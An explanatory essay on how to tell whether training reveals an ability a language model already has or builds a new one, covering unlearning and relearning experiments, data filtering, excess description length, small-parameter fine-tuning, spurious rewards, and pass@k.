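Developers sometimes try to remove knowledge from a trained model by training it further, which is called *unlearning*. If the model then stops giving the right answers, either the knowledge is gone or the model has only stopped using it. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) introduces a way to tell which has happened.

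They collected facts that nobody could work out from one another, such as the years of major events in the twentieth century. They applied three unlearning methods to all the facts, mostly in Meta's Llama 3 with eight billion weights. One method makes the correct text less probable, another disrupts the model's activations when it reads about the topic, and the third trains it on wrong answers. Then they retrained the model on 628 of the facts and tested it on 157 others.

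Their measure compares the unlearned model with the original after both have had the same retraining:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model ÷ accuracy of the original

Both accuracies are for the withheld facts. For facts the model had learned in its original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. Guessing inflates this figure a little, because a model that guesses among four options is right about a quarter of the time. If the original scored 80%, guessing alone would give a recovery rate of about 31%, which is far below 88%.

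The withheld answers must have been in the unlearned weights, because the retraining data did not contain them and, by design, the facts it did contain gave no clue to them. Deeb and Roger count an answer as completely removed only if the unlearned weights have no *mutual information* with it, meaning that knowing the weights tells you nothing about the answer. For example, the World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it had dated from 1949, complete unlearning would have left the same weights, apart from chance differences. A model that reliably picks 1948 must have weights that still depend on the real date.

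This inference is much stronger than the one from "very little" fine-tuning, because the length of the retraining doesn't matter if the retraining never supplies the answers. The food in Tolman and Honzik's maze likewise held no information about the route.

Deeb and Roger checked the method with the birthdays of invented people. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached at most 31.2% on the withheld ones after retraining on the rest, so the retraining taught it little or nothing about them. They also taught a model the birthdays using only the first half of its layers, then ran the unlearning on only the second half, so that the information had to survive. The unlearning lowered accuracy on the birthdays the model was meant to forget to 35%, and retraining quickly brought it back to 83%.

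However, when the model had learned the birthdays by fine-tuning and the unlearning could affect all of its layers, two of the three methods gave recovery rates below 35%, close to what the untaught model achieved by guessing. The birthdays may have been removed, but Deeb and Roger warn that failing to recover facts does not prove they are gone. Each fact might be hidden in a different way, so that uncovering some would not uncover the rest.

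The method also works only for facts that can be separated from one another. Deeb and Roger point out that it would be hard to apply to an ability such as programming, because practice on some programming problems helps with others. The same is true of the coat problems. A model retrained on 200 of them might solve the next one because it still knew how to solve them, or because it had learned how from the 200.

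Later work on unlearning mostly supports Deeb and Roger's conclusion. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that harmless text can bring back content a model seemed to have forgotten, and that text with a similar sentence structure does this better than text on the same topic. This suggests that the text is not reteaching the content. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) describes a way to recover knowledge without retraining. The researchers ran a separate unlearning on made-up material, measured how it shifted the model's activations, and subtracted that shift from the activations of the model they were testing. Forgotten facts came back although the tested model's weights stayed the same, so the recovery can't be attributed to a second model. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) concludes more generally that existing methods tend either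 to leave the knowledge recoverable or to severely damage the rest of the model.

### Models that never had the material

If unlearned models recover knowledge because it is still in their weights, models that never acquired it should behave differently. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, after removing documents that contained terms from the sensitive area of biology. They then fine-tuned these models, and others in which they had only suppressed the knowledge, on ordinary Wikipedia text. The suppressed knowledge soon came back. The filtered models did no better on the topic than before, presumably because they had no such knowledge to recover. They were also quite resistant to learning the topic when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on about 300 million tokens of text about it. However, they could use a passage containing the answer when it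 was in the context.

It is hard to be sure that a model was never trained on some material. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) note that OpenAI's GPT-2 learned some French from phrases scattered through English documents. They therefore filtered out medical text token by token instead of removing whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, became so poor at predicting medical text that an unfiltered model could match it with about one seven-thousandth of the training compute. Such a filter makes knowledge scarce but doesn't guarantee that none gets in.

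Filtered models sometimes catch up after very little fine-tuning. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed the most medical fifth of the training text for a model with about a billion weights. After fine-tuning on only 100,000 tokens of medical papers, about the length of one short book, the model predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. By Harding and Sharadin's standard, this would be evidence that it already had the ability. Some medical knowledge had probably slipped through the filter, but the fine-tuning could also have taught the model the papers' style and vocabulary, which make up much of what it has to predict.

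Glarou and Jaggi also fine-tuned a model whose original training included regular steps to make medical text less probable. It needed about 2.1 million tokens to catch up, twenty times as many. Those steps may have made medicine harder to learn as well as leaving less of it in the weights, so the amount of fine-tuning a model needs is an unreliable measure of what its weights already contain.

Rosati and colleagues extend this objection using O'Brien and colleagues' models. They rewrote the models' weights in ways that changed how fast a model learns but not the function it computes. After one such change, the filtered model reached 69.3% accuracy on the questions it was training on, up from 58.5% without the change. The unfiltered model reached 68.9% in the same number of steps. A different change made the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the filtered one. Rosati and colleagues conclude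 that filtering may do little or nothing to make a model resist fine-tuning.

That conclusion seems too strong for three short runs on one set of questions. On questions left out of the training, the rewritten filtered model scored 54%, compared with 60% for the unfiltered model, but the results varied enough between runs that the gap may be due to chance. Still, Rosati and colleagues are right that speed alone is poor evidence, since neither rewriting changed anything the model could do before the fine-tuning began. The same objection applies to Harding and Sharadin's "very little compute", but not to a successful recovery in Deeb and Roger's experiment, because a model can't learn a date, quickly or slowly, from retraining that never mentions it.

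## How much information fine-tuning adds

A developer can measure fine-tuning in tokens or computing time, but neither shows how much the model learned. A model that learns the task from the first five coat problems still processes the other 995 in the training set. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) propose measuring the information that the model absorbs. They hypothesize that revealing an ability takes few bits of information and building one takes many.

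If the girl can solve many new kinds of problem after her teacher's eight-word question, the question can't have contained everything she needed. We can make this argument quantitative by counting bits of information.

### Excess description length

A *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of p, its loss in bits is

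−log₂ p

This comes to one bit for a probability of a half, two bits for a quarter, and about 0.2 bits for 87%.

Suppose a developer trains a model on n examples, one at a time. Just before the model trains on each example, she records its loss on that example, which gives her ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and so on up to ℓₙ. The sum of these losses measures how surprising the answers were to the model as it learned. But even the finished model would find new answers a little surprising, so part of the sum has nothing to do with learning. To estimate that part, she tests the finished model on new examples and multiplies its average loss, L, by n. Subtracting this leaves the *excess description length*, or EDL:

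EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − nL

EDL measures how much worse the model did on first seeing each example than the finished model would do on a similar one, summed over all the examples.

Suppose two models both start with a loss of 2 bits per coat problem and finish with a loss of 0.2 after a thousand problems. The quick model's loss stays at 2 for the first five problems and then drops to 0.2. Its loss on each of those five was 1.8 bits higher than the finished model's would be, so it absorbed 5 × 1.8 = 9 bits. The slow model's loss falls evenly over the whole thousand, so its average is 1.1, which is 0.9 above the final loss, and it absorbed about 1,000 × 0.9 = 900 bits. The two models would get identical scores on tests before and after training.

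Donoway and colleagues explain the measure with a story about sending messages. Alice has fine-tuned a model and wants Bob to have it too. Bob has an identical copy of the original model and all the training questions, but none of the answers. Alice sends him the answers one at a time instead of sending billions of weights. Her code uses fewer bits for answers to which the current model assigns a higher probability, so an answer with a loss of 2 bits takes about 2 bits to send. Bob decodes each answer with his copy of the model. He and Alice then train their copies on that example in exactly the same way, so the copies stay identical for the next answer.

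With the quick model, Alice sends 209 bits: 10 for the first five answers and 199 for the rest. With the slow model, she sends 1,100. After training, sending a thousand new answers would take 200 bits with either model. The difference, 9 bits for the quick model and 900 for the slow one, is the EDL, the information her messages added to the model. If Bob trains on the same examples again, Alice sends nothing more, but the extra training may lower the final loss and so increase the EDL.

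### Coin flips, single examples and formats

If the yes-or-no answers to the training questions are set by coin flips, each answer takes one bit to encode throughout training. The finished model's loss on new questions is also one bit, so the EDL is zero on average. Over repeated passes the model may memorise thousands of these answers, but this does not help it predict new ones. When Donoway and colleagues shuffled the answers in real training data, the EDL fell almost to zero, as expected.

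A single example can have a large effect if it shows the model which rule to use. Donoway and colleagues point out that the right response to "What is 2 + 2?" might be "4", "2 × 2" or "a simple addition problem". Suppose a model has eight such rules, assigns them equal probability, and is given an example for which each rule produces a different answer. The correct answer had a probability of one in eight, so it carries 3 bits of information. It also identifies the rule, which the model can then use to answer every later question. Three bits are enough, even if the rule is very complicated, because they only select a rule the model already had. For examples in a prompt, this is called task recognition.

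Donoway and colleagues add that a yes-or-no answer can contribute at most one bit to the EDL, however many rules it eliminates. That limit holds only on average. If one rule in eight predicts "yes", a "yes" takes 3 bits to encode, although such answers will be rare.

A model's loss can drop sharply just because it learns the format of the answers. For example, a model may work out that the coat cost 32 pounds but write just "32" where the training examples have "The answer is 32". It soon learns the longer form, but so does a model that cannot solve the problem, and the loss drops in both cases. On a small training set, building an ability can therefore look like revealing one. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the tokens that contain the answer itself, or teaching the format beforehand.

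EDL can be low even when the model did not already have the ability. Learning one invented person's birthday takes about 8.5 bits, since there are 365 possible dates. That is less than the quick model absorbed from its coat problems, even though the birthday was certainly not in the weights. But the birthday answers only one question, while the quick model improved on every coat problem. Donoway and colleagues make a related point about rules that apply to only part of a test. A rule that saves one bit on 1% of the questions lowers the average loss by only 0.01 bits, even if the rule is entirely new to the model. A low EDL is therefore evidence that fine-tuning revealed an existing ability only when the improvement is large and broad.

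### How revealing and building should differ

Donoway and colleagues predict that EDL will behave differently in the two cases as the developer uses more training data. The two imaginary models show why, if she stops training after 10, 100 or 1,000 examples and calculates the EDL each time:

| Examples | Quick model, total bits | Quick model, bits per example | Slow model, total bits | Slow model, bits per example |
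|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 9 | 0.09 | 9 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 9 | 0.009 | 900 | 0.9 |

The quick model has nothing more to learn after five examples, so its bits per example keep falling. The slow model's bits per example rise, because each new example helps it predict all the others better. After 100 examples both models have absorbed 9 bits, but the quick model's loss has dropped by 1.8 bits and the slow model's by only 0.18. Donoway and colleagues therefore expect bits per example to fall and the total to be small relative to the improvement when fine-tuning reveals an ability, and expect a larger total, with bits per example rising at first, when it builds one.

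They attribute the rise to the fact that a new ability often has many parts. They imagine a task with K separate concepts, each of which the model learns from a single example. Early on, an example teaches one concept, but the model still doesn't know most of the others, so the average loss barely changes. The bits per example peak after about 1.8 × K examples, when the model has seen most of the concepts, and then decline as more examples repeat what it knows.

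In the experiments, adapters did about as well as full fine-tuning until they had taken in a certain amount of information, and then fell behind. That limit was roughly 0.01 to 0.1 bits of EDL per trained weight when the task called for an existing ability, and 1 bit or more when the model had to learn a new one. For an adapter with a million weights, that is 10,000 to 100,000 bits for revealing an ability and at least a million for building one.

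The higher threshold may reflect adapters running out of storage capacity. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2025) estimates that language models can store about two bits of factual knowledge per weight. *How Many Bits Can an Adapter Write?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) finds that adapters also store a couple of bits per trained weight. An adapter that has stored more than one bit per weight could therefore be nearly full.

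The adapter's limited capacity can't explain the lower threshold, because an adapter of the same size stores ten to a hundred times as much information when the model is learning something new. Donoway and colleagues suggest that a model which already has the ability has little left to learn from the data, but they consider the cause of both thresholds an open question. Until it is answered, the thresholds are patterns observed in certain models and tasks, and a weak basis for defining what counts as revealing or building an ability.

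### Teaching a component first

*Bits That Count*, the companion paper with the full experiments, appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. It reports the same patterns in several model families and in tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning. In many cases, a few bits from a single example brought out much of the performance a model could reach.

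Researchers can't directly check whether a model had an ability before they trained it. If few bits are the only sign of an existing ability, then the claim that existing abilities take few bits is circular. Donoway and colleagues avoided this problem by changing what the model knew in advance. They taught it a component skill, such as multiplication written with the usual operator sign, before measuring EDL on the target task. The task then showed the signs of revealing an ability, where it had previously shown the signs of building one. The thresholds fell by a factor of about 10 to 100, and the bits per example fell with more data instead of rising.

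This is good evidence because, as in the maze experiment, the researchers knew what the learner had learned beforehand.

*A Theory of Understanding* (2026) gives a simple account of how a prerequisite could have this effect. It describes a learner who starts with concept a, can get from a to b, and can get from b to any of four further concepts. A teacher needs only 2 bits to indicate one of the four, but the learner can't make sense of those bits before reaching b.

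In the experiment, the model had already absorbed the bits it needed for multiplication at an earlier stage of training, before the measurement began. EDL measures what one stage of training adds to one set of weights, so the same task can require building an ability in the original model but only revealing it in a version that has been trained further. If the measurement started from random weights, nearly everything a language model can do would count as built.

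### Thirteen numbers

The size of the change to the weights limits how much information fine-tuning can add. Changing 100 weights, each stored in 16 bits, adds at most 1,600 bits, however long the training lasts. If such a small change greatly improves the model, most of what the task requires must have come from the frozen weights.

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed up to half of the gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95% of the gap required training thousands or tens of thousands of weights. The result held for models of different sizes and families, including reasoning models, and for various kinds of task.

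Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) went further in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model from Alibaba with 7.6 billion weights by training only 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes (208 bits), enough space for 26 letters of plain text. An ordinary adapter for a model of about that size has millions of weights. Their method, TinyLoRA, prepares a few fixed random changes to each layer, built from the most important patterns in the layer's existing weights. Training then determines only how much of each change to add, and all the layers can share the same few amounts.

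In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own solutions and a program rewards those with the right answer. Trained this way, with only 13 numbers adjusted, the model solved 91% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Training it to imitate example solutions reached only 83% with 13 numbers, and imitation generally needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning.

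Morris and colleagues think imitation needs more space because an example solution contains many details that don't matter, such as its choice of words, and the model has no way to separate them from the details that do. A reward for a right answer gives at most one bit per attempt, but that bit records whether the attempt succeeded. The model made four attempts at each of 7,500 problems in each of three passes, so the rewards could have supplied up to 90,000 bits, far more than the 208 bits the update could hold.

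Morris and colleagues give the model's original score as 76% in their text but 88.2% in a table, so training may have improved it by 15 points or only about 4. Their results on harder problems are more persuasive. The original model averaged 40.3% across six sets of mathematics problems, compared with 50.1% for the model with 13 trained numbers and 55.2% for a fully fine-tuned model. Training 13 numbers therefore produced about two thirds of the gain from training every weight.

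Twenty-six bytes are too few to store much mathematical knowledge. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and that fine-tuning only had to change its style, for example by making it write longer solutions. They also found that Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to do equally well, perhaps because the Qwen models had seen similar problems in their original training. All of these tests were in mathematics, so other subjects may need larger updates.

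A small update still does not prove that the original model could do the task. Rosati and colleagues' toy model could do neither of its two opposite tasks, yet one bit, which set a single weight to 1 or −1, was enough to make it perfect at either. The Qwen model, unlike the toy, already solved many of the problems, so it clearly had some of the ability. If a 26-byte update worked on a model that always failed, it would show that the model needed very little more, but not that it needed nothing.

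### Rewards that contain no information

A reward can also contain no information about the task at all. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey research on faulty rewards and use a simple formula for how informative a reward is:

J = 1 − a − b

Here a is the proportion of wrong answers that receive a reward, and b is the proportion of right answers that don't. A perfect reward has a J of 1. If a coin flip decides the reward, a and b are both one half, so J is 0, and a simple theory of training predicts that the model will learn nothing. The experiment by Lv and colleagues in the survey roughly matched this prediction. A Qwen model still learned well when they reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, but it learned nothing at 50%.

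Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, got a very different result with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model Alibaba had trained especially for mathematics. Rewarding correct answers raised its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 29.1 percentage points. Rewarding answers at random raised it by 21.4 points, and rewarding only answers that matched a particular wrong one raised it by 24.1. The random rewards can't have taught the model any mathematics, so they seem to have only revealed an ability it already had.

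Part of the gain came from the model's existing habit of writing its solutions as computer code, even though it had no way of running the code. Before the training, it did this in 65% of its answers, and 60.9% of those were correct, compared with 28.0% of the others. Training with uninformative rewards raised the proportion of code to 90% or more. Shao and colleagues found that prompting the model to use code also improved its score, so the unaltered model already did better when it worked this way.

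But the switch to code can't explain the whole gain. The original proportions give a score of 49.4%. If code rose to 90% of answers and each kind of answer stayed as accurate as before, the score would be about 58%, but random rewards brought it to about 71%. Other habits must have changed too, or the answers written in code must have become more accurate. Shao and colleagues present code as only one example of what such training can amplify.

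In a later version of their paper, Shao and colleagues trace the effect of random rewards to the training algorithm. To keep training stable, the algorithm limits how far a single update can shift the model's probabilities. They argue that this limit favours behaviour the model was already likely to produce, so training can strengthen that behaviour even when the rewards are meaningless. They also say that these gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". This fits their description of the training as eliciting strong mathematical reasoning, provided that revealing an ability doesn't count as improving it.

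The effect depends heavily on the model. Shao and colleagues found that uninformative rewards mostly failed to improve Llama and OLMo models, and sometimes made them worse. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) confirms the contrast between Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a Llama model but explains it differently, suggesting that the Qwen model may have seen the test problems during its original training, so that random rewards helped it recall the answers. The version of the Qwen model that Alibaba had already fine-tuned to follow instructions gained very little, as one would expect if that fine-tuning had already brought out most of the model's ability.

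Other researchers doubt that the gains are as large as they seem. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that Shao and colleagues, like several other groups, underestimated the original models' scores, which better prompting alone would have raised. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that random rewards did not reliably help in its experiments and sometimes did harm. It also questions whether the limit on updates explains the gains. Gupta and Joshi consider the matter unresolved.

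Under all of these explanations, the model did not learn mathematics from the coin. They differ on whether the training revealed a good way of working, memorised answers, or only the ability to respond properly to a badly chosen prompt. Testing on unfamiliar problems can help to distinguish them. Shao and colleagues also used the 2025 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, which were written after the models' training data ended. Correct rewards had a clear advantage on these problems, while the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. This suggests that memory explains some of the gain on MATH-500, though the gains on AIME might also have been smaller because it is a harder test.

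The published version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends training with uninformative rewards as a routine control. Under this control, at most 7.7 of the 29.1 points gained on MATH-500 with correct rewards would be due to the mathematical information in those rewards. Even those 7.7 points might come from existing abilities that random rewards don't bring out. A separate question is whether reinforcement learning can take a model beyond what it could already achieve in many attempts.

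### What the count depends on

EDL depends on how the developer trains the model as well as on what the model has already learned. If she makes each adjustment to the weights a tenth as large, the quick model might need 50 examples instead of 5. It would then absorb 90 bits but end up with the same ability. Donoway and colleagues see this dependence as a virtue, because some training methods do extract information more efficiently than others. They advise using the same method for every model in a comparison.

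That advice does not remove the problem. Rosati and colleagues' faster-learning rewrite of a model gives the same outputs as the original before training, but the two could still get different EDLs under the same training method.

Slow training can also make the EDL larger than the information in the weights. If a developer trains a single 16-bit weight in such small steps that the loss falls evenly over a thousand examples, the formula implies that the model absorbed 900 bits, but the weight can hold only 16. The other 884 bits come from inefficient training. A low EDL is therefore more informative than a high one. If any training method produces a broad ability from few bits, few bits were enough, whereas a high EDL might mean only that the developer used a poor method. The length of the shortest program that turns the original model into the improved one would not depend on the training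 method, and it would measure prompts and weight changes on the same scale.

The measure also covers only training with fixed answers. In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers, so Alice has no list of correct ones to send. Donoway and colleagues leave this for future work. The 208 bits in Morris and colleagues' update are a limit on what the changed weights can store, so they are not directly comparable to the 9 or 900 bits of EDL in the coat-problem example.

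EDL measures how well a model predicts answers, not how it arrives at them. If the old price in every training problem happened to be a multiple of eight, a model could lower its loss by learning to favour multiples of eight. This would raise its EDL even if it still could not work back from a part to the whole. A low EDL also does not show that a model understood the problems before fine-tuning, since it may already have had a crude shortcut. A tester would still have to change the numbers and the wording, as Harding and Sharadin recommend, to find out what the model is doing.

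### A boundary or a matter of degree

Donoway and colleagues' model of a task with many concepts suggests a gradual difference between revealing and building an ability. They describe the difference as qualitative, and a hundredfold gap between thresholds seems to support them. Suppose a task has 1,000 concepts and learning each one saves 1.8 bits whenever it comes up. A language model that lacks 10 of them will eventually absorb about 18 bits, one that lacks 100 will absorb 180, and one that lacks all of them will absorb 1,800. The mathematics does not set a number of missing concepts at which revealing turns into building.

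The rise and fall in bits per example does not separate revealing an ability from building one either. By the same mathematics, a task with only ten concepts also shows a rise, peaking at about 18 examples. A tester whose smallest training set had 50 examples would see only the decline and might conclude that the model already had the ability.

The results on small updates are gradual too. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* finds that performance rises with the number of trained weights along a logistic curve, a smooth S-shape. The curve has no break, at a hundred weights or anywhere else, that would separate revealing an ability from building it.

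Rewards assigned by coin flip carry no information about mathematics, so any real improvement from them had to draw on what the model already had. Most fine-tuning is harder to classify because it supplies at least some information about the task. The tester then has to decide how much is too much to count as revealing an ability rather than building one.

Real abilities may still cluster at the two ends, with few in between. A developer could test this by adapting Donoway and colleagues' multiplication experiment, teaching copies of the same model a tenth, a half or nine tenths of the component skill before measuring EDL on the target task. If the thresholds fell steadily as the share taught increased, the difference would be one of degree. A sudden fall would be evidence that the model had acquired something it could then use as a whole.

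## Copies, resets and repeated attempts

A developer can give different training to copies of one model and compare the results. A teacher has only one of each pupil. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called her difficulty the fundamental problem of causal inference. His example is a fourth-grader who could spend a year on either a new arithmetic programme or the standard one. Write Yₜ for the test score the child would get after the new programme (the treatment) and Y꜀ for the score after the standard one (the control). The effect of the new programme on this child is

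Yₜ − Y꜀

We can observe one of these scores but never both, so we can't observe the effect.

Holland describes two ways around the problem. The statistical way is to compare groups, as Tolman and Honzik did with their rats, but this gives only the average effect.

The other way, which Holland calls scientific, relies on assumptions about the thing being tested. People who flick a switch to find out whether it works the light assume that the light would have responded the same way a minute earlier (*temporal stability*), and that observing the room with the switch off did not change what the switch would do next (*causal transience*). Someone with two units can instead assume that both would respond identically (*unit homogeneity*) and treat only one.

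The girl with the coat problem satisfies none of these assumptions, because she may be tired on Friday, she remembers Thursday's hint, and nobody else is exactly like her. A frozen model in a fresh context satisfies all of them. Its weights are the same on both days, clearing the context removes the hint, and a tester can check bit by bit that two copies of the file are identical. Testing the hint still means comparing separate runs, since no single run can both receive the hint and go without it. But the assumptions that link those runs follow from how the program works, whereas a laboratory scientist can usually only prepare two samples carefully and hope that they don't differ in anything important.

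Truong and colleagues divide changes in ability into two kinds. Change *within a session* happens during the test, through feedback, practice or fatigue. Change *between sessions* happens while the tester is away, through private study, forgetting or growing up. If both occur, a pupil's answers may not show how much each contributed. Suppose the girl gets 40% of her problems right at the start of Monday's lesson and 60% at the start of the next one a week later. The lesson may have raised her score by 30 points, of which she then lost 10 by forgetting. Or the lesson may have added 5 points, and her older brother's teaching during the week the other 15.

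Truong and colleagues suggest ways to separate the two, such as asking some questions without feedback, or varying the length of the sessions and the gaps between them. A tester with a frozen model doesn't need these methods, because the model doesn't change between sessions. Its responses can still change during a session, and even the order of the examples in a prompt can affect them. But the tester can isolate these effects by asking the same question in fresh contexts that differ in only one respect.

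### Two hundred problems, with and without a hint

Suppose a tester gives a frozen model 200 problems, each once with a hint and once without, and clears the context every time. The results might look like this:

| | Solved without the hint | Not solved without the hint | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved with the hint | 80 | 50 | 130 |
| Not solved with the hint | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 90 | 110 | 200 |

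The hint raised the model's score from 45% to 65%. With the hint, the model solved 50 problems it had failed without it, but failed 10 it had solved. On those 10, the hint may have led the model away from a method that was working.

An experiment on two groups of pupils would show only how many in each group solved the problem. If 65% of the pupils with the hint solved it and 45% of the others did, the hint might have helped 20% of pupils and harmed none, or helped 55% and harmed 35%. The scores would be the same either way, so the teacher could not tell which had happened or which pupils the hint had helped.

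The result in the table is also very unlikely to be luck. If the hint made no difference to the model's chances on any problem, the 60 problems with differing results should split about evenly, and a split as uneven as 50 to 10 would happen less than once in a million tests.

The 50 problems in the top right are the only ones where the hint could have revealed an ability or supplied something new. The table doesn't show which it did, because it records whether the hint made a difference but not what information the hint contained. The tester should examine these problems further, for instance by trying a hint with a wrong method.

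### When a reset is incomplete

The most common complication is chance, because the program usually picks tokens partly at random. Suppose that for 40 of the 200 problems, the model has a 50% chance of solving each one, with or without the hint. On average, 10 of these 40 will land in each of the four inner cells of the table. Chance would then account for all 10 problems where the hint seemed to hurt, and for 10 of the 50 where it seemed to help.

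The tester can have the model attempt each problem many times in each condition and compare the success rates. Holland's conditions then apply to the model's chance of success, which stays the same from one attempt to the next even though the answers vary. She could instead make the program always choose the most probable token, but people may not use the model that way.

Even then, two runs can produce different answers. Computers round the results of long sums, and the rounding depends on the order of the additions, which can change with the number of conversations the hardware is handling at once. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference may determine which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer depends on that choice.

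Anyone who tests a model through a company's website also has to trust the company not to change it. Truong and colleagues report that, on their scale, the estimated ability of successive versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on a safety test rose from −0.63 in January 2023 to 0.99 in June, then fell to 0.02 in November. A tester who asked questions without a hint in June and with one in November might have blamed the hint for a difference caused by the change of model.

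A product may use several models. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, points out that some versions of GPT-5 send each message to one of several internal models, depending on the prompt, so adding a hint could change which model answers. If the product saves notes from earlier conversations, those notes may also include the hint when the tester asks questions meant to be without it. A tester avoids most of these problems by running a stored copy of the weights herself.

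### One prompt, every copy

Suppose the tester publishes her hint. By the next day, anyone with a copy of the model can use the hint to solve 65% of such problems instead of 45%. Every copy can now do better, including those that aren't running, though none has changed. A teacher's good question spreads much more slowly because each child has to hear it.

By the argument from the retained base, each copy of the model was already disposed to succeed with that hint. People have only discovered this and recorded it in their notes, and the model is unchanged. It would therefore be odd to say that millions of copies gained an ability overnight. The discovery still matters to the company that sells the model, since its customers can now get more out of the product.

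We therefore have to decide whether the ability belongs to the weights, a running copy, a copy together with its prompt, or a whole group of copies. Philosophers face a similar choice when they discuss whether language models have minds. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers asks which entity a user is talking to. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, review the candidates he considers and add some of their own.

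One candidate is the model, in the sense of the abstract function that its design and weights define. Beckmann and Butlin report that Chalmers rejects this candidate because an abstract function need not be running anywhere and doesn't change during a conversation, and because models behave very differently in different contexts. A particular piece of hardware is no better a candidate, because a company may process the first message of a conversation in New York, the second in Texas and the third in California, while each machine also works on other people's conversations.

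The remaining candidates are tied to the conversation. A *virtual instance* is the model as it runs on a single conversation, whatever hardware it uses. Chalmers prefers the *thread*, a series of instances, each of which receives the conversation so far from the one before. A thread can continue even if the company switches models halfway through. Congdon thinks this still assumes too much continuity. In principle, someone could alternate between two companies' models at every token, and he expects the reply would stay coherent. He concludes that if threads exist at all, they exist at the level of single tokens, each produced by some weights and the text before it.

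Beckmann and Butlin defend the virtual instance against the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who argues that little besides the transcript connects one step of a conversation to the next. They calculate that in Llama 3 70B, after only 100 tokens, 64,000 attention links carry information to the next prediction (8 for each of 80 layers and 100 earlier positions). These links may matter for whether there is a lasting mind, but they matter less for abilities, because anyone who runs the same transcript through the same weights gets the same links again.

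Two of Chalmers's objections to the model become advantages when the question is about abilities. The model does not change during a conversation, and an ability should stay the same while somebody tests it. Varied behaviour is not a problem either, since one person can speak both French and German. The third objection, that an abstract function can't do anything by itself, seems easy to answer. When people say that a type of car can reach 200 kilometres an hour, they mean that any car of that type can do so when somebody drives it.

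It therefore makes sense to credit the weights with an ability that came from training, such as solving coat problems. For the card game invented this morning, it is more natural to credit a copy that has the rules in its context, since no other copy can play. A thread can also lose an ability without losing any information. Suppose the company moves a conversation about the card game to a weaker model after the third turn. The rules are still in the thread, but the new model may play badly because the skill in using them was in the first model's weights.

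Beckmann and Butlin allow that there may be no single correct way to divide language models into minds. The same is probably true of dividing them into units that have abilities, and the choice of unit is harmless as long as the tester states it. The choice matters most for groups, because a group of copies may be able to do something that each copy nearly always fails to do.

### At least one success

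If each attempt has a probability p of success, the probability that k independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The table compares a model that solves a hard problem once in a hundred attempts with one that guesses at random among four options:

| Attempts (k) | Hard problem, p = 0.01 | Four-option guess, p = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 25% |
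| 10 | 9.6% | 94.4% |
| 100 | 63.4% | over 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | over 99.99% |

*Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds, averaged over a set of problems. With a frozen model, a hundred copies making one attempt each is equivalent to one copy making a hundred attempts with its context cleared in between. A person who tried the same problem a hundred times, by contrast, would get bored or learn from their mistakes.

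The guesser knows nothing, but with 100 attempts its score is almost perfect. By this measure it beats a pupil who knows the answers to 90 of 100 questions but gives the same wrong answers to the other 10 on every attempt.

The measure is so generous because it counts a problem as solved if any attempt was right, even if nobody could tell which one. To use the answer, somebody has to pick it out. Picking one option out of four takes 2 bits of information, which is the whole answer, so the guesser has contributed nothing. Picking the one correct proof out of 100 attempts takes at most about 6.6 bits, but a page of proof contains far more, so most of it must have come from the model. Success in many attempts is therefore good evidence of an ability when answers are long and hard to hit by luck, but very weak evidence when they are short.

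### Whether reinforcement learning goes beyond the base model

Researchers have used pass@k to test whether reinforcement learning builds abilities or only makes a model use those it already has. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before this training (*base models*) with the same models after it, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with a single attempt at each problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9 percentage points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts.

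For example, suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each of 100 problems, and training raises that chance to 90% on 70 of them but reduces it to zero on the other 30.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 63% |
| 10 | 18% | 70% |
| 100 | 87% | 70% |

Yue and colleagues found that as training went on, the model's average score rose but the share of problems it solved within 256 attempts fell. The training made the model far more useful to somebody who wants one answer, while reducing the number of problems it could solve at all.

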